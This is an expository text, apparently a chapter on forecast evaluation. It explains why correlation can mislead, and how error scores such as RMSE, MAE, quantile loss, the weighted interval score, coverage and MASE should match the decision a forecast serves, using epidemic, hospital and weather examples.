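When little is predictable, the forecasts with the smallest squared error stay close to the mean. If a forecast is constant, the formula for $r$ divides zero by zero, so the correlation is undefined. Some researchers set it to 0 by convention, as in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026). An average of correlations across many places can therefore depend on whether the software drops constant forecasts or counts their correlations as 0.

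Nearly constant forecasts have a defined correlation, but it can be meaningless. Suppose the hospital forecasts 50 every week except one, when it forecasts 50.1. Then $r$ is 0.61 if the exception is week 5, the busiest week, and −0.61 if it is week 7, the quietest. The RMSE is almost the same in both cases, at 1.85 and 1.89. Correlation doesn't depend on the size of the forecast's movements, so a difference of 0.1 admissions in one week, which rounding alone can cause, can determine whether the forecasts appear moderately good or appear to move in the wrong direction.

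### What a low correlation rules out

A fair criticism of forecasts with no correlation is that they don't help predict when the outcome will be higher or lower. In the eight-week example, the hospital forecast 50 for both the busiest week (53 admissions) and the quietest (47). Admissions averaged 50.5 in the weeks with a forecast of 51 and also in the weeks with a forecast of 49. The forecasts would not have helped a manager who could pay for one extra shift decide which week to add it to.

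The forecasts predict the direction of change no better than a constant forecast of 50 admissions. In the same six of the seven weeks from week 2 onwards, both correctly indicate whether admissions will rise or fall from the week before. The constant is right so often because admissions tend to move back towards the average after an unusually busy or quiet week.

The objection therefore holds whenever a decision depends on differences between outcomes, as in choosing which weeks to staff more heavily, deciding which districts to visit first, or spotting the turning point of an epidemic. Small errors from a calm period are especially poor evidence about turning points. *Prediction of measles elimination in Côte d’Ivoire by 2030* reports that most of its forecasts fell within 15% of observed cases in the stable years before 2018, but errors grew from 2020 onwards, when sudden peaks appeared.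 White and León also note that forecasts of infectious diseases tend to do worst when numbers change quickly.

Other decisions depend only on the level. A hospital that needs to know whether capacity for 55 admissions will be enough gets the right answer from these forecasts in all eight weeks. Correlation can't help with that question, because it ignores a constant bias.

### When an error is small enough to be useful

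A forecast is useful if its error is within the decision's tolerance and smaller than the error of a baseline forecast available to the user at the time. The tolerance is the largest error the user can accept without serious consequences.

The user should base the tolerance on the decision the forecast will inform, and set it before seeing the scores. Bland and Altman gave the same advice in 1986 for comparing instruments. They wrote that a difference of 10 litres per minute between two breathing meters would not affect a patient's treatment, but a difference of 100 probably would. Forecasters sometimes set a general tolerance instead. *Improving influenza forecast in the tropics and subtropics*, a study of Hong Kong, counts a forecast of weekly incidence as accurate if it is within 25% of the observed value, and a forecast of the peak's timing as accurate if it is within a week. These limits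 make models easy to compare, but a hospital with no spare beds may need a stricter limit.

Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, calculated how large an error in forecasts of COVID-19 beds each of 42 Maryland hospitals could tolerate. They took the number of beds each hospital typically added or removed on days when its capacity changed and multiplied it by the days between the forecast and the outcome. A hospital that can change its capacity by two beds a day can therefore correct an error of 14 beds in a forecast made a week ahead. They divided each error by this tolerance and capped the result at 1, so 0 is a perfect forecast and 1 is a useless one. The cap reflects their assumption that all errors too large for the hospital to correct do the same harm, which may fit wasted beds better than untreated patients.

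The second condition is necessary because a forecast can be within the tolerance and still add nothing to a simple baseline. *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* points out that repeating the latest value can produce a high $R^2$ while giving health authorities little useful information. Beating a baseline isn't enough on its own, because a forecast can halve the baseline's error and still miss by more than the hospital can handle.

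Suppose the hospital in the example can handle errors of up to three admissions. Its forecasts stay within that limit every week, while persistence is off by four in three of its seven weeks. The forecasts are useful if persistence is the only alternative. If the hospital had a year of records showing an average near 50, it could have done slightly better by using that average instead. If it could handle errors of up to five admissions, even persistence would have been good enough.

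### Published cases

Sainbhi, Froese and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Series Autoregressive Models for Point and Interval Forecasting*, forecast brain oxygen saturation and judged their errors acceptably small, although the correlation between forecasts and actual readings varied substantially across methods. They used forehead sensors to take the readings from healthy volunteers, spinal-surgery patients and people with brain injuries. One of their four methods fitted a model to the first 80% of each recording and forecast the rest. The median RMSE was about 1.3 percentage points in healthy people, 3.2 in people with brain injuries and 3.9 in surgery patients.

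Sainbhi and colleagues describe the errors from all four methods as "essentially under 2%" and clinically irrelevant. With this method, only the healthy group's errors are under 2%. Another method had a median RMSE of about 924 in people with brain injuries, for a quantity that cannot exceed 100. The analysis compares the four methods with each other but not with a simple baseline. Repeating the last reading might have worked equally well, since long-range forecasts from models of this type are often nearly flat. So even for healthy people, the evidence covers only the first condition.

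*An integrated GIS and remote-sensing framework for district-level dengue risk assessment* compares a risk index with dengue incidence in 20 administrative blocks in northern India. The index maps risk rather than forecasting it over time, but the same test applies. The correlation was 0.164, and the RMSE of 2.1 came from a line fitted to those same 20 blocks. Since $r^2$ is 0.027, using the average incidence for every block would have given an RMSE only about 1% higher. The low correlation is a serious problem because such an index would naturally be used to decide which blocks need attention first, and its rank correlation with incidence was −0.003. The true correlation is uncertain with so few blocks, but these results give no reason to use the index for ranking.

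*Machine Learning Versus Traditional Statistical Models for Emergency Department Volume Forecasting* (Huang, Okonkwo and colleagues, 2026) forecasts daily visits up to a week ahead at a department that sees about 85 patients a day. The best models had an MAE of 9.6 patients and an $R^2$ of about 0.51, which implies a correlation of at least 0.7, moderate rather than low. Noise accounts for some of the variance the models missed. If visits were Poisson around a known rate, the highest possible $R^2$ would be roughly 0.75.

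Huang and colleagues chose margins of 5, 10, 15 and 20 patients that a department might absorb without being seriously over- or understaffed. The best models were within 20 patients on about 90% of days. A department that can handle 20 extra patients, nearly a quarter of its daily load, could plan with these forecasts on most days, but one that can handle only five would often have the wrong number of staff. All five models were fitted statistical or machine-learning models. Adding a forecast that repeats the count from the same weekday a week earlier would show how much of that accuracy a department could get without fitting a model.

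## When a high correlation hides a poor forecast

A forecast can correlate almost perfectly with outcomes and still mislead its users. Correlation is unaffected by some errors, such as a constant bias. It can also be high because of differences that take no skill to predict, such as those between summer and winter or between large and small states.

### Wrong level and wrong amplitude

Suppose a second model forecasts the eight weeks of hospital admissions, which averaged 50. Each of its forecasts equals $3 \times (\text{admissions} - 50) + 70$.

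| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 48 | 52 | 50 | 49 | 53 | 51 | 47 | 50 |
| Forecast | 64 | 76 | 70 | 67 | 79 | 73 | 61 | 70 |
| Error | 16 | 24 | 20 | 18 | 26 | 22 | 14 | 20 |

The pairs lie exactly on a rising straight line, so $r = 1$. The RMSE is 20.3, ten times that of the earlier forecasts, which had a correlation of zero. In Murphy's 1988 decomposition, the potential skill is 1 and the actual skill is −117.

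The mean error of 20 shows the bias, and the ratio of the standard deviations shows that the forecasts vary three times as much as the admissions. Subtracting 20 from every forecast still leaves an RMSE of 3.7, twice that of a constant forecast of 50. To make the forecasts perfect, the hospital would also have to divide their remaining departures from 50 by three, and it would have to estimate both corrections from earlier weeks.

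Google Flu Trends, a discontinued system that estimated influenza activity from internet searches, had large errors in the 2012–13 season despite a high correlation. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) compared it with repeating the previous week's CDC figure for the percentage of doctor visits that involve influenza-like illness. The two methods had almost the same correlation with the true figure that season, 0.926 for Google and 0.924 for repetition. But Google's RMSE was 4.45 times as large, about 2.2 percentage points against 0.5, because it greatly overestimated the epidemic.

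### Forecasts that arrive late

Now suppose weekly admissions follow a smooth yearly wave between 20 and 180, and the forecast repeats the value from four weeks earlier. A sine wave and a copy of it delayed by $d$ weeks have a correlation of

$$r = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{52}\right)$$

which is 0.89 for four weeks. The forecast reaches its peak a month late. When admissions pass 100 on the way up, the forecast is 63, and when they pass 100 on the way down, it is 137. The Joint Working Group calls correlation a good measure of phase error, meaning error in timing, but it barely responds to short delays in a slow wave. A delay of one week lowers $r$ only to 0.993.

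An evaluator can check for a delay by comparing each forecast with the observation from one week before its target date, then two weeks before, and so on, and plotting the RMSE for each shift. Well-timed forecasts have their lowest error at a shift of zero. In this example, the RMSE falls from 27 with no shift to 20, 14, 7 and then 0 at four weeks, which is the length of the delay. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) defines a similar measure, the best-alignment lag, as the shift at which two series correlate most strongly.

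Another test correlates week-to-week changes instead of levels:

$$r_{\text{change}} = \text{corr}(f_t - f_{t-1},\; o_t - o_{t-1})$$

If the forecast repeats last week's value, its change this week equals the observed change last week. The test then measures whether successive observed changes are similar, which they often aren't in an irregular series. Yang and colleagues applied the test to US influenza estimates from 2009 to 2015.

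| Method | $r$ of levels | $r$ of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat last week's value | 0.961 | 0.436 |
| Autoregression on the last three weeks | 0.964 | 0.385 |
| ARGO, which adds internet searches | 0.986 | 0.758 |

The autoregression, a weighted sum of recent values, responded late to sudden changes despite its high correlation. Yang and colleagues' model, ARGO, could respond sooner because it uses search data, and people search for symptoms before the CDC publishes its figures.

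Correlating changes doesn't reveal the four-week delay in the pure sine wave, because the changes form another sine wave with the same delay and their correlation is also 0.89. Only the shifted comparison reveals it. Taking differences also amplifies noise, so the correlation can be low even when the timing is right. The test doesn't detect bias either. In the 2011–12 season, Google Flu Trends had a higher correlation of changes than ARGO (0.484 against 0.286), although its RMSE was nearly four times as large.

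A delay is harder to correct than a bias. Moving the forecasts four weeks earlier on a chart makes them match the observations, but doing this in real time would require data that don't exist yet. The forecaster needs more recent data or a model that can predict changes before they appear in the data.

### A shared season or trend

Seasons can produce a high correlation between forecasts and outcomes that have nothing else in common. Suppose the normal temperature at a site varies over the year with a standard deviation of 8 °C, and individual months depart from normal by random amounts with a standard deviation of 2 °C. A forecaster takes the normal temperature for each month and adds an unrelated random number, also with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The correlation between the forecasts and the outcomes is $8^2/(8^2 + 2^2) = 0.94$, but adding the random numbers made the forecasts worse,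 raising the RMSE from 2.0 °C for the normal temperature alone to 2.8 °C.

For this reason, guidance from ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, recommends subtracting climatology before correlating. If $c_i$ is the climatology for the place and time of year of pair $i$, the uncentred anomaly correlation is

$$\text{AC} = \frac{\sum (f_i - c_i)(o_i - c_i)}{\sqrt{\sum (f_i - c_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (o_i - c_i)^2}}$$

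In the example, this and the centred version are both zero, apart from chance variation, because the random additions are unrelated to the weather. Forecasters often calculate the anomaly correlation across the points of a map instead of over time, and ECMWF describes it as one of the most widely used measures for verifying forecast maps.

Anomaly correlation still ignores amplitude, so doubling every forecast anomaly leaves both versions unchanged. Murphy and Epstein showed what else lies between this correlation and skill over climatology. Let $r_a$ be the centred anomaly correlation, let $s_f$ and $s_o$ be the standard deviations of the forecast and observed anomalies, and let $m$ be the average observed anomaly divided by $s_o$. Then

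$$\text{skill} = \frac{r_a^2 - \left(r_a - \dfrac{s_f}{s_o}\right)^2 - \left(\dfrac{\text{bias}}{s_o}\right)^2 + m^2}{1 + m^2}$$

The terms in $m$ matter in an unusual season. Suppose a summer averages 2 °C warmer than normal, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and a forecaster predicts exactly 2 °C above normal every day. Climatology has an MSE of 8 and the forecaster has an MSE of 4, so the forecaster's skill is 0.5. The centred anomaly correlation is undefined because the forecast anomalies are constant, so it does not reflect the correct prediction of a warm summer. The uncentred anomaly correlation is 0.71.

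Radok and Brown (1993), in *Anomaly correlation and an alternative*, object that the anomaly correlation still depends partly on how closely forecasts and observations each follow the climate. They prefer the partial correlation, which removes the part of each series that has a linear relation with climatology:

$$r_{fo \cdot c} = \frac{r_{fo} - r_{fc}\,r_{oc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{fc}^2)(1 - r_{oc}^2)}}$$

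Here $r_{fo}$ is the ordinary correlation, and $r_{fc}$ and $r_{oc}$ are the correlations of forecasts and observations with climatology. In the temperature example these are 0.94, 0.97 and 0.97, and the partial correlation is zero. However, some errors that change the anomaly correlation leave the partial correlation unchanged. An example is a model that makes every summer too hot and every winter too cold, in proportion to the normal cycle.

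A shared trend has the same effect as a shared season. If sales grow by 10 units a month for five years, with random departures of 20 units, a forecast with the right growth and unrelated departures of the same size has a correlation of 0.99 with actual sales. Subtracting a fixed average does not help, because the trend remains in both series. The evaluator has to subtract the trend itself or correlate the monthly changes. Either gives a correlation near zero. Predicting the growth is useful, but a straight line fitted to past sales could predict it too.

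### Places of different size

Evaluators often pool forecasts for many places to get a larger sample. Suppose two states average 100 and 1,000 admissions a week. In each state the forecasts have the right average, but their weekly variations are unrelated to those of the admissions, and both have a standard deviation of 20. The correlation within each state is zero. With equal numbers of weeks, the pooled covariance is the average covariance within the states plus the covariance of the state averages, so

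$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{0 + 450^2}{20^2 + 450^2} = 0.998$$

Each state's average is 450 away from the overall average of 550. The pooled correlation is almost perfect because the forecasts correctly place one state near 100 and the other near 1,000. But their RMSE is 28, compared with 20 for forecasting each state's average. Skill based on MSE is also misleadingly high, at 0.996, when the baseline is the overall average. Measured against each state's own average, it is −1.

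Pooling can also hide a strong correlation within each state. Suppose the states average 100 and 140, with the same standard deviation of 20, and the forecasts follow every weekly movement exactly but are 40 too high in the first state and 40 too low in the second. The correlation is 1 within each state but zero when the states are pooled.

An evaluator can avoid both errors by calculating $r$ separately for each place and reporting the range as well as the average. A large gap between the pooled value and the separate values means differences between places are affecting the result.

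This matters for a well-known line of influenza research. In *Graph Message Passing with Cross-Location Attentions for Long-Term ILI Prediction*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced one of the first graph neural networks for epidemic forecasting, which treats places as connected points and learns how they influence each other. One of their data sets covers 49 US states, with weekly patient counts from 0 to 9,716. They write, "We do not distinguish regions in evaluation", and their correlation formula pools all pairs of predicted and observed values. The model had a correlation of 0.859 fifteen weeks ahead.

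Deng and colleagues trained the model on counts rescaled to run from 0 to 1 in each state, but converted the forecasts back to patient counts to calculate the RMSE. Their notation suggests that they did the same for the correlation, in which case lasting differences in patient counts between states contribute to the correlation of 0.859. The result doesn't show how much of that correlation comes from predicting when influenza will rise and fall within a state. More recent work, such as *Computation for Epidemic Prediction with Graph Neural Network by Model Combination* (2025), still reports correlation and RMSE on US state, US regional and Japanese data.

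### False skill from mixed climates

Pooling can also distort scores for forecasts of events. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather beyond each island's usual temperature range. Temperatures vary randomly around a warm average on one island and a cold average on the other. They simulated 40,000 days, drew random forecasts from those ranges, and scored them on whether the temperature would be above zero.

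These forecasts should have no skill, but they had positive skill on three standard scores, and it grew as the islands' climates moved apart. One was the Brier skill score, which compares the mean squared error of probability forecasts with a baseline's. If the islands' averages are one standard deviation above and below zero, the forecast probabilities are about 84% and 16%. The pooled baseline is 50% on both islands, and the forecasts' skill against it is about 0.46. That baseline fits neither island, and when each island's own frequency is used instead, the skill is roughly zero.

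In a second experiment, the forecasts had no skill on one island and a correlation of 0.9 on the other, where the event was also much more common. Hamill and Juras used the equitable threat score, which measures hits as a share of all occasions when the event was forecast or occurred, after allowing for hits expected by chance. The score was −0.002 on the first island and 0.533 on the second. These average 0.27, but pooling the days from both islands gave 0.499, because almost every hit came from the second island.

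Real rainfall forecasts showed a similar gap. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of one- to two-day forecasts for the contiguous United States on whether more than 5 mm would fall in a day. The pooled score was 0.415, but the score was about 0.28 when they divided the country into six groups by how often such rain falls and averaged the groups' scores, weighted by area. The pooled score depended more on wet areas, where the forecasts also did better. It may suit someone who cares mainly about where rain is common, but it doesn't describe performance at a typical location.

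Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group of places with similar climates separately when there are enough data. Another option is to redefine the event relative to local conditions, such as a temperature above the local median, so that it is equally common everywhere. They also advise checking that climatological forecasts score zero before trusting any other result. In the two-state example, the pooled correlation fails this check, since always forecasting each state's average gives a correlation of 0.999.

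### What a simple rule already achieves

Even a correlation calculated separately for each region needs a baseline. Santillana, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Cloud-based Electronic Health Records for Real-time, Region-specific Influenza Surveillance*, estimated the current week's influenza-like illness in ten US regions before the CDC published it. Their model, ARES, combined recent CDC figures with up-to-date records from doctors' practices. From January 2012 to June 2015, its correlation averaged 0.972 across the regions.

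An autoregression that used only the CDC figures for the previous two weeks had an average correlation of 0.941, so a simple rule already achieved most of the correlation. Adding the health records reduced the average RMSE from 0.37 to 0.26 percentage points, a 30% drop that is easy to miss because the correlation rose only slightly. Santillana and colleagues note that models based only on past values typically have high correlations but lag the true figures by one to two weeks. In Region 7, in the Midwest, however, the autoregression had both a higher correlation than the new model (0.958 against 0.938) and a lower RMSE (0.40 against 0.51).

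Correlation and RMSE also disagreed within this study, as the national results and those for Region 3, around Pennsylvania and Virginia, show.

| Method | National $r$ | National RMSE | Region 3 $r$ | Region 3 RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression on two past weeks | 0.958 | 0.31 | 0.932 | 0.50 |
| Linear model of current health records | 0.984 | 0.33 | 0.982 | 0.56 |
| ARES | 0.996 | 0.10 | 0.987 | 0.23 |

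In both cases, the linear model had a higher correlation than the autoregression but also a larger error. Given its correlation in Region 3, correcting the level and amplitude of its forecasts would have reduced its RMSE to 0.26 or less, which is less than half its actual error. Santillana and colleagues had already refitted this model each week on all the earlier data, so recalibrating on past data does not always reduce the error as much as a high correlation suggests is possible.

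Some quantities are so persistent that almost any forecast of them correlates well with the observations. Ahnaf and Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales*, forecast a drought index one month ahead for the eight divisions of Bangladesh. The index adds up rainfall, minus the water that evaporation could remove, over 3, 6 or 12 months and compares the total with what is normal for the season. Consecutive values of the 12-month version share 11 months of data, so last month's value is already a good forecast.

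| Months in the index | $r$ of persistence | $r$ of the five models | Best skill over persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.657 | 0.706–0.772 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.781 | 0.797–0.854 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.925 | 0.926–0.938 | 0.15 |

The forecasts with the highest correlations improved least on persistence, which repeats last month's value. For the 12-month index, even the best skill score had an uncertainty interval that included zero. XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees, had a slightly higher squared correlation than persistence on this index (0.859 against 0.855) but a larger RMSE (0.323 against 0.309). Choosing XGBoost for its correlation would have given users less accurate drought forecasts than persistence.

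## Choosing the score that fits the use of the forecast

A health department can use the same influenza forecast for several purposes. Its budget depends on expected total admissions over the winter. A ward manager may want the number of admissions in a typical week, while whoever orders oxygen wants a level that demand will rarely exceed. A team with one mobile clinic needs to know which districts will be worst affected, and a manager approving staff leave needs the date of the peak. When the future is uncertain, these purposes have different best forecasts, so they need different scores.

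### Means, medians and quantiles

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the theory for matching a score to a question. Let $F$ be the forecaster's probability distribution for the outcome $Y$, and let $t$ be the feature of $F$ that the user wants, such as its mean. A score $S(x, y)$ gives the penalty for forecasting $x$ when $y$ occurs. The score is consistent for that feature if, for every $F$, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than $t$ when outcomes follow $F$. Forecasters who believe $F$ then have no reason to report anything other than $t$. The term comes from a 1985 article by Murphy and Daan, and it is narrower than Murphy's later use of "consistency" for the match between a forecast and the forecaster's belief.

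Squared error is consistent for the mean. If $Y$ has mean $\mu$, the expected squared error of a forecast $x$ is $(x - \mu)^2$ plus the variance of $Y$. Only the first term depends on the forecast, so the expected error is smallest when $x = \mu$.

Absolute error is consistent for the median. Raising a forecast slightly makes the error smaller if the outcome is above it and larger if the outcome is below it. These effects balance at the median, where the outcome is equally likely to be above or below the forecast.

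Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, gives the two directions different weights:

$$\text{QL}_\tau(x, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - x) & \text{if } y \ge x \\ (1 - \tau)(x - y) & \text{if } y < x \end{cases}$$

The best forecast is now the $\tau$ quantile, the value that the outcome has a probability $\tau$ of falling below. The user's costs determine $\tau$. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, describe a buyer who pays $C$ for each unit of a resource and loses $L$ for each unit of unmet need. The best purchase is the quantile at level $\tau = 1 - C/L$. If the hospital pays 100 for each bed and loses 1,000 for each bed it lacks, it should plan for the 90% quantile.

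The differences can be large when outcomes are skewed. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for weekly admissions is lognormal, meaning that the natural logarithm of admissions has a normal distribution, here with a standard deviation of 1. The median is 100, the 90% quantile is 360, and the mean is $100e^{0.5} = 165$ because a few very busy weeks pull it up. The table shows the expected scores of three forecasts, where MAPE is the mean absolute percentage error, the average miss as a percentage of the outcome.

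| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 251 | 132 | 68% |
| 100 | 226 | 113 | 113% |
| 165 | 216 | 126 | 197% |

Each forecast is the best possible on one of the scores. A forecast of 37 has the lowest MAPE, but admissions would exceed it in 84% of weeks. MAPE divides each error by the outcome, so overshooting in a quiet week raises MAPE far more than undershooting in a busy one. Over 52 such weeks, the expected total is about 8,570 admissions. A budget based on the forecast with the best MAE would allow for 5,200, and one based on the forecast with the best MAPE for about 1,900.

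Gneiting simulated forecasters predicting a volatile asset value one day ahead for 100,000 days without knowing which score would apply. A statistician who knew how the values arose forecast the true mean each day, a pessimist always forecast 0.05, and an optimist always forecast 5. The statistician had the lowest MSE (5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist). But the pessimist had a slightly lower MAE (0.96 against 0.97) and a much lower MAPE, and the optimist did best when the error was a percentage of the forecast instead of the outcome. If the statistician had known that absolute error would apply, forecasting the median would have given an MAE of 0.86. Gneiting concludes that evaluators should either announce the score beforehand or ask for a specific feature, such as the mean or median, and use a score that is consistent for it.

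Forecasts are still often scored with a measure that doesn't match them. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) and *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) both calculate the RMSE of median epidemic forecasts. The second paper notes that rankings can depend on the error measure, and uses RMSE to match the squared error used in fitting the model. In the lognormal example, the median's RMSE is only 4% higher than the mean's, so the mismatch matters most when models have similar scores or outcomes are more skewed than in that example.

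More than one score can be consistent for the same feature. For positive outcomes, $y/x - \ln(y/x) - 1$ is also consistent for the mean, and it depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast. An evaluator who needs expected totals for places of very different sizes can therefore use it instead of MAPE, without letting the largest places dominate the average. Some features, such as the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases (which banks call conditional value-at-risk), have no consistent score.

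### Where correlation fits

MAE, MSE and quantile loss are averages of scores computed separately for each forecast and its outcome. Correlation is not such an average, because each pair's contribution depends on the other pairs through the sample means and spreads. It is undefined for a single forecast, and for two forecasts it is 1, −1 or undefined, regardless of the size of the errors.

A forecaster therefore can't use correlation to decide which number to report for next week. Over a long record, forecasting the mean each time gives the highest possible correlation, but so does forecasting three times the mean plus 70. Any consistent score for the mean would rate the first forecast as better.

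Correlation is still suitable when the user needs a ranking or plans to convert the numbers before using them. For example, the concentration of a virus in wastewater has different units from hospital admissions, so an RMSE between them has no meaning. The correlation between the two, after removing their shared seasonal pattern, shows whether a conversion is worth building. Once the conversion exists, the evaluator should score the converted forecasts on later data.

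When a forecast is used to decide which districts to visit first, rank correlation is usually a better score than Pearson correlation. It replaces each value with its rank, so one very large district can't determine the result. The evaluator should calculate it across districts separately for each date, because pooling dates mixes differences between districts with the rise and fall of the epidemic. If the team can visit only three districts, the share of all cases that occurred in the three it chose is an even more direct measure.

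### Scoring a whole distribution

A department that will base several decisions on one forecast needs that forecast to cover the whole range of possible outcomes. It should then use a proper score, the counterpart for distributions of a consistent score for single numbers. With a proper score, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a proper score that extends absolute error. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $x$, and $y$ is the observed value,

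$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{y} F(x)^2\,dx + \int_{y}^{\infty} \left(1 - F(x)\right)^2 dx$$

The CRPS measures the gap between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and those of a perfect forecast, which are 0 below the observed value and 1 from there upwards. The score is in the units of the data, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error.

However, comparing one model's CRPS with another's MAE is unfair. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a forecaster who knows the distribution exactly has an expected CRPS of $0.56\sigma$, while the median of the same forecast has an MAE of $0.80\sigma$. Stating the uncertainty lowers the score by 29%, even though the central forecast is the same.

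Many epidemic forecasts consist of a median and some prediction intervals, not a full curve. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score them. A central prediction interval from $l$ to $u$ with a stated probability of $1 - \alpha$ receives the interval score

$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbf{1}(y < l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbf{1}(y > u)$$

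The first term is the width of the interval, so the score penalizes wide intervals even when they contain the outcome. The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the other terms apply only when the outcome falls outside the interval. These terms are larger for intervals with higher stated coverage. A miss by one unit adds a penalty of 4 for a 50% interval and 20 for a 90% interval.

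The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ intervals with the median $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Suppose a forecast of admissions has a median of 100, a 50% interval from 80 to 130 and a 90% interval from 50 to 200, and 220 people are admitted.

| Part of the forecast | Score | Weight | Weighted score |
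|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 100 | 120 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 50% interval, 80 to 130 | 50 + 4 × 90 = 410 | 0.25 | 102.5 |
| 90% interval, 50 to 200 | 150 + 20 × 20 = 550 | 0.05 | 27.5 |

The weighted scores sum to 190, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 76. This is lower than the median's absolute error of 120 because the forecast gave some probability to values much closer to 220. Of the 76 points, 8 come from the widths of the intervals and 68 from forecasting too low. Evaluators often report this split to distinguish vague forecasts from biased ones.

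Suppose a more confident forecaster gives the same median but a 50% interval of 95 to 105 and a 90% interval of 90 to 110. With 220 admissions, the WIS rises to 115. If 100 people had been admitted, the confident forecast would have scored 1.4 and the wider one 8, although both medians would have been correct.

The WIS also equals twice the quantile loss averaged over the median and all the interval endpoints, so it is consistent for each of those quantiles. With many evenly spaced levels, it approximates the CRPS. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater, describes it as the de facto standard among epidemic forecasters.

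The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed value. It ignores how close the rest of the distribution was to that value. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. If the outcome is 190, the first has the better logarithmic score because its wider tail makes 190 slightly more probable. The second has the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because more of its distribution lies near 190. The second is also more useful for planning beds, because its 95% quantile is 128 beds instead of 118. Bracher and colleagues suggest using the logarithmic score where a single badly misguided forecast would be very harmful. But it requires a full distribution and becomes infinitely bad if the forecast gave the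 outcome zero probability.

### Why coverage belongs beside the WIS

Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside a prediction interval, and it should be about 90% for 90% intervals. A low average WIS doesn't guarantee this, because forecasts that are usually close to the outcome can score well even if their intervals are too narrow. A planner who relies on those intervals would then run out of beds more often than expected.

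Coverage can't replace the WIS either. A forecaster who knows nothing about the epidemic could reach 90% coverage by giving a very wide interval nine times in ten and a very narrow one the tenth time.

With 50 independent forecasts, well-calibrated 90% intervals could easily contain anywhere from 41 to 49 outcomes. Epidemic forecasts for neighbouring places and weeks are not independent, because one unexpected wave can put dozens of outcomes outside their intervals. Coverage can therefore remain uncertain even with a large data set. Overall coverage can also be correct when coverage in some periods is poor. If the intervals contain all 40 outcomes in quiet weeks but only 5 of 10 in epidemic weeks, overall coverage is exactly 90%. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) splits the interval score into components to detect such problems, as Gneiting and Resin split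 the MSE, and suggests doing the same with the WIS. A simpler check is to report coverage separately for quiet and epidemic weeks.

### Comparing errors across scales

Evaluators who average over places or products of different sizes often use MAPE. Gneiting collected three business surveys, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage errors. These errors favour low forecasts. Forecasting five cases when one occurs is an error of 400%, while forecasting one when five occur is an error of 80%. Percentage errors also become unstable when the observed value is near zero. If no cases occur, the error is infinite, or undefined if the forecast was also zero.

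Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead. It divides the MAE by the average error that one-step persistence made on the data available before the forecasts began:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE of the forecasts}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|o_t - o_{t-1}|}$$

Here $T$ is the number of past observations. In the earlier eight weeks of hospital admissions, the average absolute change from one week to the next was 2.86. If forecasts for the following weeks have an MAE of 2, their MASE is 0.70. The divisor is fixed before the forecasts begin, so the best forecast is still the median.

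Hyndman and Koehler tested a range of measures on three series: one with repeated values, the monthly returns of Disney shares, and the monthly sales of a lubricant. Only the MASE was usable for all three, because the others produced infinite or undefined values. The MASE fails only if the past values never change. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds that the MASE suits the standard tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, while various other measures do not. The divisor is a one-step error, so a MASE of 2 for forecasts several weeks ahead means that their errors were twice as large as those of one-week persistence in the past, but persistence over several weeks may have done even worse than the forecasts.

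For epidemics, another option is to take logarithms of the forecasts $f$ and observations $o$ before scoring them. The absolute error becomes $|\ln(f/o)|$, which is 0.69 whether the forecast is half or double the observed value. For small errors it is close to the percentage error.

Measuring error on a log scale also suits exponential growth. Suppose 100 cases grow at a continuous rate of 0.2 a week for four weeks, reaching 223. A forecaster who assumes a rate of 0.1 predicts 149, which is about 73 too low. Another who assumes 0.3 predicts 332, which is about 109 too high. Both rates are off by 0.1, so both forecasts have an absolute log error of 0.4, which is 0.1 multiplied by four weeks.

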